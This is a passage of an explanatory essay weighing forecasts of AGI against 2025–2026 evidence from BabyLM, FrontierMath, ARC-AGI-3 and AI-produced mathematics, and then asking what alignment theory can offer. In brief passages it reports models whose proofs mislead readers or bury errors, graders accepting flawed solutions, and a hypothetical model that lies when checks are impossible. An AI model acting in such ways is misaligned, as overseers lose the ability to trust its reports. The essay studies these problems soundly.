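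### What the BabyLM Challenge found

Demski no longer shares Benson-Tilsen's view that LLMs' need for enormous amounts of data is a sign that something is missing. He used to believe that transformers couldn't represent concepts as people do, and so had to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation. He changed his mind mainly because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. He says entrants reached the level of GPT-2 by adjusting the network's design and going over the same text more times, which should have been impossible if his earlier view were right.

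A child hears 2 to 7 million words a year. The main track of the BabyLM competition therefore limits training data to 100 million words, and a smaller track limits it to 10 million. The organisers calculate that Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

The results of the first round, held in 2023, were in some ways better than Demski claims. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner averaged 0.74 across the tests, while Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 0.71. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the winner scored 0.85 and Llama 2 scored 0.84. Each BLiMP question is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. But on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks,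 the winner scored 0.78 and Llama 2 scored 0.84, even though the winner had extra training on those tasks and Llama 2 had only seen examples in its prompt. The winner's overall lead came mostly from a test of whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones.

None of this directly confirms that a model reached GPT-2's level, because the organisers compared the entries with Llama 2 and an older model called RoBERTa, not the original GPT-2. The winner was also a different kind of model, which fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. And it went over its 100 million words more than 450 times, far more repetition than a child gets. Warstadt and colleagues note that it processed about as many samples as BERT, an earlier model whose training set was some thirty times larger.

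Later rounds limited the number of passes to ten. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists no entry in the 100-million-word track with a higher average than GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers retrained under the new limit. Some entries in the smaller track beat their baselines. The organisers also found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for this kind of learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is awkward for Demski, who expects much of the coming progress to depend on models learning within a prompt and reasoning at length.

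In 2023 the organisers of the BabyLM challenge thought human-level results were likely within a few years. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer has consistently reached human level on any test of syntax. On BLiMP, one such test, the best score in their comparison is 0.86, little changed since 2023, while individual people score nearly 0.9. The models do much worse on harder constructions. A small model with GPT-2's design scored 0.65 on a test of the grammar that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether it had read 10 million words or 50 million. Children have adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns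 4 and Goes Multilingual*, invited papers for the challenge's fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

When Demski brought up GPT-2's level, Benson-Tilsen asked whether he meant that the models did much worse than people. Demski answered that the teams had small budgets and that a company might reach GPT-4's level with the same amount of text, though nobody has shown this. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computing and scores in the text-only tracks, but none of those teams had a company's resources. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives Demski more support. It examines how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. It estimates that combining repeated passes over the text, larger networks, stronger safeguards against memorising and groups of models that pool their predictions could match the baseline's best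 result with 5.17 times less data.

A fivefold saving is useful to a company that is running out of text. But Warstadt and colleagues put the gap between LLMs and children at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and a fivefold saving would still leave a factor of roughly 200 to 2,000. So Demski is right that some of the waste exists because companies had little reason to avoid it, but the evidence doesn't yet show that ordinary improvements can remove the rest.

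### How much a new paradigm would share with LLMs

The few-insights view predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce quick human judgement, and that adding memory, attention and some form of reinforcement learning might be enough to reach AGI. He claimed only that this was plausible, which is a weaker claim than Demski's forecast. He wanted alignment researchers to prepare for prosaic AGI because they could already study the methods involved, but could only guess at methods that nobody had invented.

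Scott Alexander's argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is meant to hold even if Christiano's prosaic AGI never arrives. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, because it seems a reasonable way to implement brain-like learning on a computer. A new paradigm would then replace only the upper layers of what AI companies have built, and they would keep their chips, data centres and engineers.

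Alexander argues that a new idea could become dangerous sooner than the transformer's history suggests. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they have now done that. If someone found a better method in 2030, a large laboratory could quickly give it enough computing to train a model the size of a human brain. He also thinks that his estimates from Lindy's law are, if anything, too slow, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will soon join them.

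Alexander also suggests that a change of paradigm might not even cause a noticeable delay. While LLMs keep improving with scale, laboratories have no reason to take a risk on anything else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at the same speed. Extending the LLM trend would therefore be the best forecast, even for someone who thinks LLMs will fail.

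Alexander's estimate of a few months seems plausible if the missing idea is an addition to LLMs, but optimistic if it is a replacement for them. Human ratings and RLVR could build on earlier training because developers applied them to models that had already learned from text. A method that replaces the LLM, as Yann LeCun wants, may have to start from the beginning, as the transformer did. By Demski's grading, GPT-1 wrote like a young schoolchild a year after the transformer was invented. If laboratories put off their riskier proposals while LLMs are making money, they will also know little about how those proposals behave at scale when they need them.

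### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

Demski's second argument is that if an idea is missing, AI can help find it. He took this partly from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research. LLMs only need to improve at the skills that AI research requires, and can catch up on the rest later. Companies already focus on programming and long tasks. As LLMs take over more of the work, researchers also see more clearly which abilities are still missing, so Demski expects large changes of method to come faster and faster.

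How much faster depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose that AI takes over a share *p* of the time it takes to reach the next important idea, and does that share *s* times as fast. The search as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the search goes about 1.8 times as fast. If it does nine-tenths of the work at that speed, the search goes about 5.3 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the search can't go more than twice as fast unless AI takes over work that fills more than half of the time. Benson-Tilsen doubts that automation would much more than double the speed, which amounts to believing that most of the time goes into hard original thought, which LLMs can't take over. Demski thinks more of the time goes into programming and experiments.

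Benson-Tilsen also objects that if LLMs aren't creative, and nothing the companies do makes them so, then LLMs can't do much creative science, including the science of making a creative machine. He asked Demski whether AGI could come quickly without creative AI or whether AI was becoming creative. Demski believes some of both.

An unoriginal process can produce something original. Evolution produced people without understanding anything, by trying an immense number of variations and keeping those that worked. A large group of LLMs could likewise propose thousands of changes to a learning algorithm, test each one and build on the best, without any of them having a deep thought. But evolution had a good test of success, which was whether an animal lived and reproduced. The LLMs would need a measurement that improves as an algorithm gets closer to originality, and there is no agreed one. The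 mathematician's theorem about revising concepts could help, because a precise account of what makes one revision better than another might give an automated search a target.

### Why automating AI research might not be enough

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that superintelligence in every field would soon follow even if companies fully automated AI research. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He thinks AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at their tests without getting much better at the abilities those tests are meant to measure.

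Reed starts by observing that AI gets good at what it practises. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for reinforcement learning, describes an engineer spending about a week on each environment to correct a single observed failure. If training on one task improved performance on most others, Reed would expect the companies to have shown it by now, and they wouldn't need to build so many environments.

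Reed says most kinds of work also give a model nothing to practise on. The internet is full of programs, so a model that learns to predict programs is learning to program. But on running a company or negotiating with an armed group, the internet has mostly advice and commentary, and hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing the work. Where those records don't exist, learning more from each example wouldn't help. Reed compares training on the commentary to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

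In his view, simulation wouldn't fill the gap either, because the AI researchers would have to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. He adds a more speculative economic argument that customers reveal their preferences about a product only when someone offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy before then.

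Reed's case is strongest against the idea that a company could secretly go from automated programming to mastery of everything within months. It is weaker against Demski's broader forecast, because AI companies sell their models to businesses and use them in their own work, and Reed agrees that this kind of deployment would eventually supply the needed practice. A reader of his essay suggested that industries where AI is easy to deploy might supply enough data by themselves. Reed also doesn't say that a fundamental idea is missing. If practice is the bottleneck, present methods could still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly. Theorists would then have more time, but their theorems would be no more likely to supply a missing idea.

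The obvious way around Reed's argument is an AI that learns on the job, as people do. A new employee learns her work without a record of a thousand earlier attempts at it. If automated researchers could invent a learning algorithm that good, they wouldn't need to collect data on every profession first. Reed answers that they couldn't tell a good algorithm from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. But they would have some real problems, in software, mathematics and their own research, as well as any number of games their models had never seen. The researchers could choose the algorithm that learned those fastest and then give it a job in a business it knew nothing about. If it learned that job about as quickly as a new employee does, Reed's argument would fail, and so would much of the case for a long delay.

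## What AI results of 2025 and 2026 show

Under both forecasts, LLMs keep improving at tasks that resemble their training and have answers a computer can check, so success at those tasks is only weak evidence for one forecast over the other. Results on tasks that a model has had no chance to practise are stronger evidence, and results in original research are stronger still, because Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes expect LLMs to fall short there. Whether AI speeds up AI research is a separate question, which matters for Demski's claim that LLMs could help find any idea they lack.

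### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly private mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

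Epoch corrected the problems between the early and late scores, so the two are not strictly comparable, but corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. According to systems-analysis.ru, the June 2026 set has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra may have learned some of the answers, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, with solutions. But even if it had learned all 28, it must have solved at least 12 others, assuming that OpenAI has received no more since.

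Demski's forecast would lead us to expect this, but a sceptic could expect it too. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) forecasts that no known method of improving LLMs will lead to AGI, but Ruthenis still mostly expected a model to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025.

If RLVR only strengthens what a model can already sometimes do, an ability that never appears in any attempt might stay out of reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models and estimated that these models would probably never solve 70% of the problems between them, however often they tried. Astra's later score on the hardest tier suggests that new models do more than reliably solve what older ones sometimes solved, so a limit on one generation of models is poor evidence of a limit on the next.

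### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model that solves a game by accident after thousands of moves scores badly.

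The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

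The two harnesses differ mostly in memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises a long history to make room for more. OpenAI found in July that without this, Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed these two settings.

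The standard harness is the right one for measuring progress from one model to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is arguably more relevant to whether LLMs can learn an unfamiliar game at all, since a person playing such a game also remembers what she was just thinking.

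ARC Prize wrongly predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Benson-Tilsen had cited LLMs' need for far more data than people as one sign of a missing idea. Within a new game, Astra needed less experience than people did, although it had already trained on vastly more text than a person reads.

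The result also counts against Byrnes's prediction that LLMs will struggle more the further a task is from their training data. He could reply that the games are closer to that data than they look, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and a developer could train a model on the public games or on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that beating them does not make Astra an AGI.

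Astra's notes are a more direct test of Benson-Tilsen's claim that LLMs don't form concepts of their own. Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and invented a shorthand for them. In one game it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and wrote its plans as a series of extensions, retractions and rotations. Benson-Tilsen could object, as he did to the experiment on unnamed functions, that the model was arranging elements it already had, since length and rotation are familiar ideas.

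### Problems nobody had solved

In a test that Epoch AI announced in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and four other models solved none (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he found most significant and difficult from the 652 that were still open. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one try per problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and three days.

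The limited budget and the need for proofs in Lean both lower the score. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch gave it further attempts with a larger budget, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Those attempts show how uneven Astra's ability is. It solved one of its first two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved, with several at most of them. So its successes were not just luck, and trying again rarely helped with the rest. A stronger model did help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

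In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are proofs of general statements. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute-force search. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

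OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of them. That percentage is only a rough guide to the success rate because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI has not published a list of the failures.

### How much of the mathematics is right

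About 42% of the main results in the October release have a complete proof in Lean. A Lean proof makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts.

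At the end of November, experts had still not fully reviewed most of the results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority. Some of these are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

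Even a Lean proof can leave people unsure of what the model has done. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which it denies. If the main ideas did come from someone else, even a correct proof would be weaker evidence of originality.

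On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. According to Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and they stress that taking part doesn't mean they certify the result. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still listed the matter as undecided. OpenAI also announced a proof about the physics of Yang–Mills fields, but it was keeping all 1,147 pages private while a committee examined them.

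These results are unlikely to all be wrong. Around 150 of the October results have complete proofs in Lean, and even a small fraction of them would establish that LLMs can solve problems that specialists had failed to solve. But mathematicians have had only weeks to study the results, and a computer check doesn't show whether the ideas in a proof are new.

### Whether the models formed new concepts

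The proofs count against Benson-Tilsen only if they contain new concepts that are useful elsewhere.

One of the most striking results in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari had thought nobody imagined proving such a result without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The paper also introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers, but specialists will have to judge whether it is a deep new idea or a skilful variation.

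Another manuscript is about whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the proof by finding a suitable definition of the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need one. If the proof is right, the model did more than copy what people had done, because it gave up an approach that had held them back for decades. The proof depends on two other new results that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

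The strongest candidate for a new concept came in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. OpenAI also announced that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional arrays of numbers. It concludes that AI is apparently creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems.

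If so, this would be close to the kind of success that should trouble Benson-Tilsen most, in which a model produces an idea that proves useful on one problem after another. Three separate programs have checked Anthropic's proof, so the theorem is probably right. But there was no documented review by mathematicians when the article appeared, and only they can say how much of the framework was already in the literature.

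Knowing which results matter is a different ability. The matrix paper relies on a lower bound for the size of circuits that check whether a list contains duplicates. Ryan Williams of MIT said problems of this kind had been almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s. If the bound is correct, it may be more important than the result about matrices. But OpenAI did not announce it, and other people learned of it when Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University read the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Nobody had fully verified the bound by early December.

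According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir doubts that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the bound, and the paper's abstract mentions it only to explain the main result. However, several mathematicians suspect that the October model generated some of its questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI has not said whether it did. The answer matters to the mathematician with the theorem about revising concepts, because a model that can prove her theorem once someone has stated it might still never have produced the question.

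### Demski's complaint about proofs

Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) details his complaint that LLMs' proofs assume their conclusions. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a while, and OpenAI's o1 fooled him for longer. He mostly expected its successor, o3, to continue the trend.

Demski also proposed a fair test for later models. A colleague had predicted that o3-pro would still make subtle mistakes, but that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski answered that he could ask the model for a version of its work that a computer could check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one.

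His complaint still partly held a year later. In early 2026, mathematicians posed a set of research problems to AI systems in the first round of First Proof. The models together solved "maybe eight". They also produced thousands of pages of garbage, the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He describes models overstating results from the literature or burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

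The strongest systems now often pass Demski's test. All five of Astra's Erdős solutions were in Lean, as were proofs of about 42% of the main results in the October release. So Demski's complaint no longer supports the claim that LLMs can't prove new theorems. His colleague's prediction has held up better, because finding the mistakes in the remaining manuscripts takes a team of mathematicians.

Demski's view that better training could fix the circular proofs seems plausible for mathematics, where a checker can penalise every false step. It is less reassuring for alignment theory, where the hard part is often stating the right theorem and no checker can test whether a definition captures what we care about.

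### Ruthenis's bear case

In *A Bear Case*, written around March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable in fixed environments, but that they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside them. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 counts against this, unless it had practised on very similar games. Ruthenis also expected reports of AI systems producing innovations on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. He complained that scientists did most of the work themselves when they chose a problem they knew to be easy and then picked the best answer. That objection doesn't fit the Erdős run, where Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and the answers were checked by computer.

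Ruthenis was too optimistic about FrontierMath's hardest tier, which lasted about nine months longer than he thought most likely. He also predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring nothing "paradigm-shifting". ARC Prize calls Astra a step change, but Ruthenis used the names GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 for models trained with about 1,000 and 10,000 times as much computing as before, and OpenAI may use them for different models.

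In the comments, a reader asked what would change his mind, and he linked to a list. Someone objected that an AI able to do the things on it, such as solving Pokémon in one attempt, would practically be AGI already. Another commenter wondered why anyone would think Pokémon required AGI. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but it is hard to conclude much from the game now.

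In the most important line of his forecast, Ruthenis wrote that if longer chains of reasoning led to mathematics being "solved", he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He expected this not to happen. Mathematics is not strictly solved, since the October model has published results on about a tenth of the problems it tried. But it is much closer to being solved than he expected, so someone who made that exception in 2025 should be much less confident in the forecast today.

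Other parts of Ruthenis's forecast remain open. He said that reinforcement learning would not carry over well to fields where success is hard to check, and results in mathematics can't test that claim. He also doubted that faster proving would lead to deep conceptual change even in mathematics, because judgments about such change are hard to check. The tensor framework might be a counterexample, if mathematicians conclude that it is a deep conceptual change. His rough guess was still that AGI was only 5 to 15 years away, because he expected only a few ideas to be missing.

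### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Unlike in mathematics, what counts as a good result in AI research depends partly on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

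This result is roughly what Benson-Tilsen would predict, since he thinks LLMs lack the original thought that research needs. Demski could also accept it as a description of mid-2026, because his forecast depends on LLMs getting good at AI research eventually. But the evidence covers only two cases, and the agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra. A larger study with current models would be more useful, especially if the judges didn't know which results came from AI.

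Anthropic looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This is consistent with the formula for partial automation, under which a company could hand most of its programming to AI and still not double its pace if its researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try and interpreting the results. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up. It fits Benson-Tilsen's doubt that automation will much more than double the pace, but it doesn't yet contradict Demski, who expects the larger effect to come later.

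The new mathematics could speed up AI. Training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication, so a much faster method would lower the cost of every experiment. OpenAI also claims an algorithm that is faster than the fast Fourier transform. But these results describe speed as the inputs grow without limit, and such an algorithm can still be slower at every size people use. According to Root.cz, the practical benefit depends on how efficiently the algorithms run on real hardware. If a model discovered an algorithm that greatly reduced the cost of training, that would be good evidence for the feedback loop Demski expects.

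Expert forecasts have not reliably predicted the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect higher scores sooner, but the scores may be weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

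### Which versions of the insight-gap view survive

LLMs can solve problems whose solutions are not in their training data. The two Erdős problems that Astra solved within the budget had no known solutions, and a computer checked both answers. Ruthenis had come close to denying that this was possible when he described the problems LLMs can solve as isolated points, each with a small neighbourhood around it. Learning from human work also does not cap LLMs at human level in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen had suggested it might when he said that a halt in the human range would be no coincidence.

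Several narrower claims have weakened. Byrnes's idea that LLMs mostly do what people did in similar situations can perhaps be stretched to cover games with no instructions and proofs that avoid the usual approach, but it then predicts less. *LLMs can't jump* called LLMs structurally incapable of inventing a cause to explain a surprising fact. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to do something like this whenever a control has an unexpected effect, so the claim now works only for much larger leaps, such as Einstein's. Benson-Tilsen's claim that LLMs don't originate concepts is more doubtful than either, and how much of it remains plausible could depend on how mathematicians judge the November results.

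These results might also confirm a version of the insight-gap view, in which an important idea was missing in 2025 and a laboratory then found it. OpenAI has not even named the model behind the October manuscripts, so outsiders can't tell whether its training involved anything fundamentally new. If it did, the sceptics were right about what LLMs lacked, but the wait they hoped for may already be partly over.

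These results do not affect Byrnes's argument from the brain, because the cortex could still have a better learning algorithm than the ones engineers use. They also do not contradict his prediction that no LLM will found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue. Benson-Tilsen asked for success at long projects with no agreed way of scoring them, but the successes of 2026 came almost entirely in games with fixed goals and mathematics with exact proofs. The agents failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which came closer to what he asked for.

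## What alignment theory can contribute under each forecast

Alignment theory can make AI safer only if researchers finish it before companies build dangerous AI and it applies to the systems those companies build. A forecast that makes one condition easier to meet tends to make the other harder. If LLMs stall, theorists probably have more time, but they don't know what kind of system to expect. If ordinary improvements will make LLMs dangerous, theorists know roughly what kind of system to expect but may have only a few years.

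### Time and fit

Suppose the mathematician with the theorem about revising concepts needs fifteen more years to turn it into a method that developers can use. If AGI arrives around 2030, her method will come too late, however relevant it is. If AGI arrives around 2075, the median forecast Benson-Tilsen gave in 2023, she will have enough time, but her method will help only if the machine revises its concepts in roughly the way she assumed.

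The chance that a theorist's work helps is the chance that she finishes in time multiplied by the chance that the finished work applies. Suppose those chances are 10% and 50% under the few-insights view, or 5% overall, and 70% and 15% under the insight-gap view, or about 10% overall. These numbers are invented, and if the 15% were 5%, her work would be more likely to help under the few-insights view. So a long wait isn't enough to make theory worthwhile. A long wait helps most with theory that assumes little about the machine, because such theory still applies when the design changes.

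Theory that assumes very little usually can't promise much. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no practical algorithm can learn every pattern a neural network can represent. Real networks learn anyway, presumably because the world has some helpful structure that nobody has described precisely. A useful guarantee has to include assumptions about that structure, and those assumptions might be wrong.

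Neither forecast ensures the condition that would make theorists' work easier. Companies have changed how they train LLMs twice since 2022, so a theory of one training method might not cover the next. Even if the insight-gap view is right, theorists might not have decades, since by Alexander's rule of thumb the missing idea might turn up within a few years. They could then have very little time to study an unfamiliar machine.

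Some results would be useful long before a complete theory was ready. For example, a proof that a popular safety method can't work would help as soon as developers believed it.

### Kosoy's case for theory

Vanessa Kosoy runs the learning-theoretic agenda, an agent foundations research programme based on the mathematics of machine learning. In an interview with Will Petillo around the end of 2023, she thought that AI capable of causing human extinction was "multiple decades" away. MIRI, which was supporting her work, had turned towards policy because it thought there was too little time for theory. Kosoy answered that a successful policy of delay only provides more time, and that developing theory is the most important use of that time.

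Kosoy mainly argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory. Someone who heats water from 20 to 90 degrees and records its volume will find a smooth trend, with no sign that the water is about to boil. AI systems might also change abruptly beyond the range that developers have tested, or companies might switch to algorithms that behave differently. Developers now mostly fix problems as they appear. Kosoy expects this to work well enough for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, but trial and error can't fix a mistake that kills everyone.

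She compares AI with climate change. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict conditions that nobody has observed. Without the physics, they would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could argue forever about its cause. She thinks AI researchers are in that position now.

Kosoy also thinks theorists can make progress without waiting for new data, because algorithms are mathematical objects. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that might describe its world, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it works only in a world simpler than itself. Her own theory, infra-Bayesianism, is about agents whose world is too complicated for them to simulate. She wants to define an aligned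 agent precisely and then find practical algorithms that provably meet the definition. The proofs could rely on well-supported conjectures, as proofs in cryptography do.

That is still far from working software. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware. One open problem it lists is to find a way of weighting possible worlds that favours simple ones, as AIXI does, but lets an agent learn and plan in a reasonable time.

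Kosoy sees several ways her theory could apply to real systems. If somebody develops a good theory of deep learning, she could combine it with her theory of agents and draw conclusions about neural networks. That would be the most useful outcome under the few-insights view, but nobody has such a theory yet. Theorists might instead invent new, provably safe algorithms. A long wait would give them time to do this, though companies would still have to choose those algorithms over familiar ones. Engineers might also imitate a provably safe algorithm in a system too complicated for proofs. Deep Q-learning, for example, uses a neural network to estimate how good each action is, imitating a simpler method that mathematicians understand well. Imitation could work under either forecast, but it gives the least assurance of safety.

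If AGI is only a few years away, Kosoy's programme probably won't be ready. Her argument about extrapolation would still be sound, and developers would have to act without the theory they need.

### A guarantee that testing cannot give

Suppose a company wants its AI model to be honest about questions that no person can answer. Testers can grade the model only on questions whose answers they know. If the model answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a lie, they can be 95% confident that it lies on fewer than about 3/*n* of questions of that kind. After 3,000 honest answers, the limit is about one in 1,000. But this limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. A model that could tell when people were unable to check its answers might behave differently on those questions.

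A theorem about how the model was trained could also cover questions that nobody can grade. One training method is debate, in which AIs argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. The judge may be unable to solve the whole problem but able to check the one step the debaters disagree about. According to UK AISI, researchers have proved that a version called prover-estimator debate produces honest answers in all but a small fraction of cases, provided that training ends in an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. The proof depends on the rules of the debate rather than a sample of graded answers, so it can extend to these questions.

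Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from UK AISI and the theory group Timaeus, wants more results of this kind, which it calls asymptotic guarantees. Such a theorem would show that enough training and data make the chance of unsafe behaviour as small as developers require.

These guarantees have serious gaps. Real training may stop before it reaches the equilibrium. An error rate of one in 10,000 still means about 100 errors in a million decisions, which is too many if a single error could be catastrophic. Resolution plans to prove its guarantees under assumptions about training, and doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks directly. It then plans to change how developers train models so that the assumptions are closer to true. Experimenters would still have to check how closely real training matches the assumptions.

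Debate suits the few-insights view because LLMs already argue in words and learn from rewards. A future machine with a different learning algorithm might also be able to debate, but theorists would have to work out again whether its training reaches the equilibrium of the debate game.

### Whether real systems resemble the theory's agents

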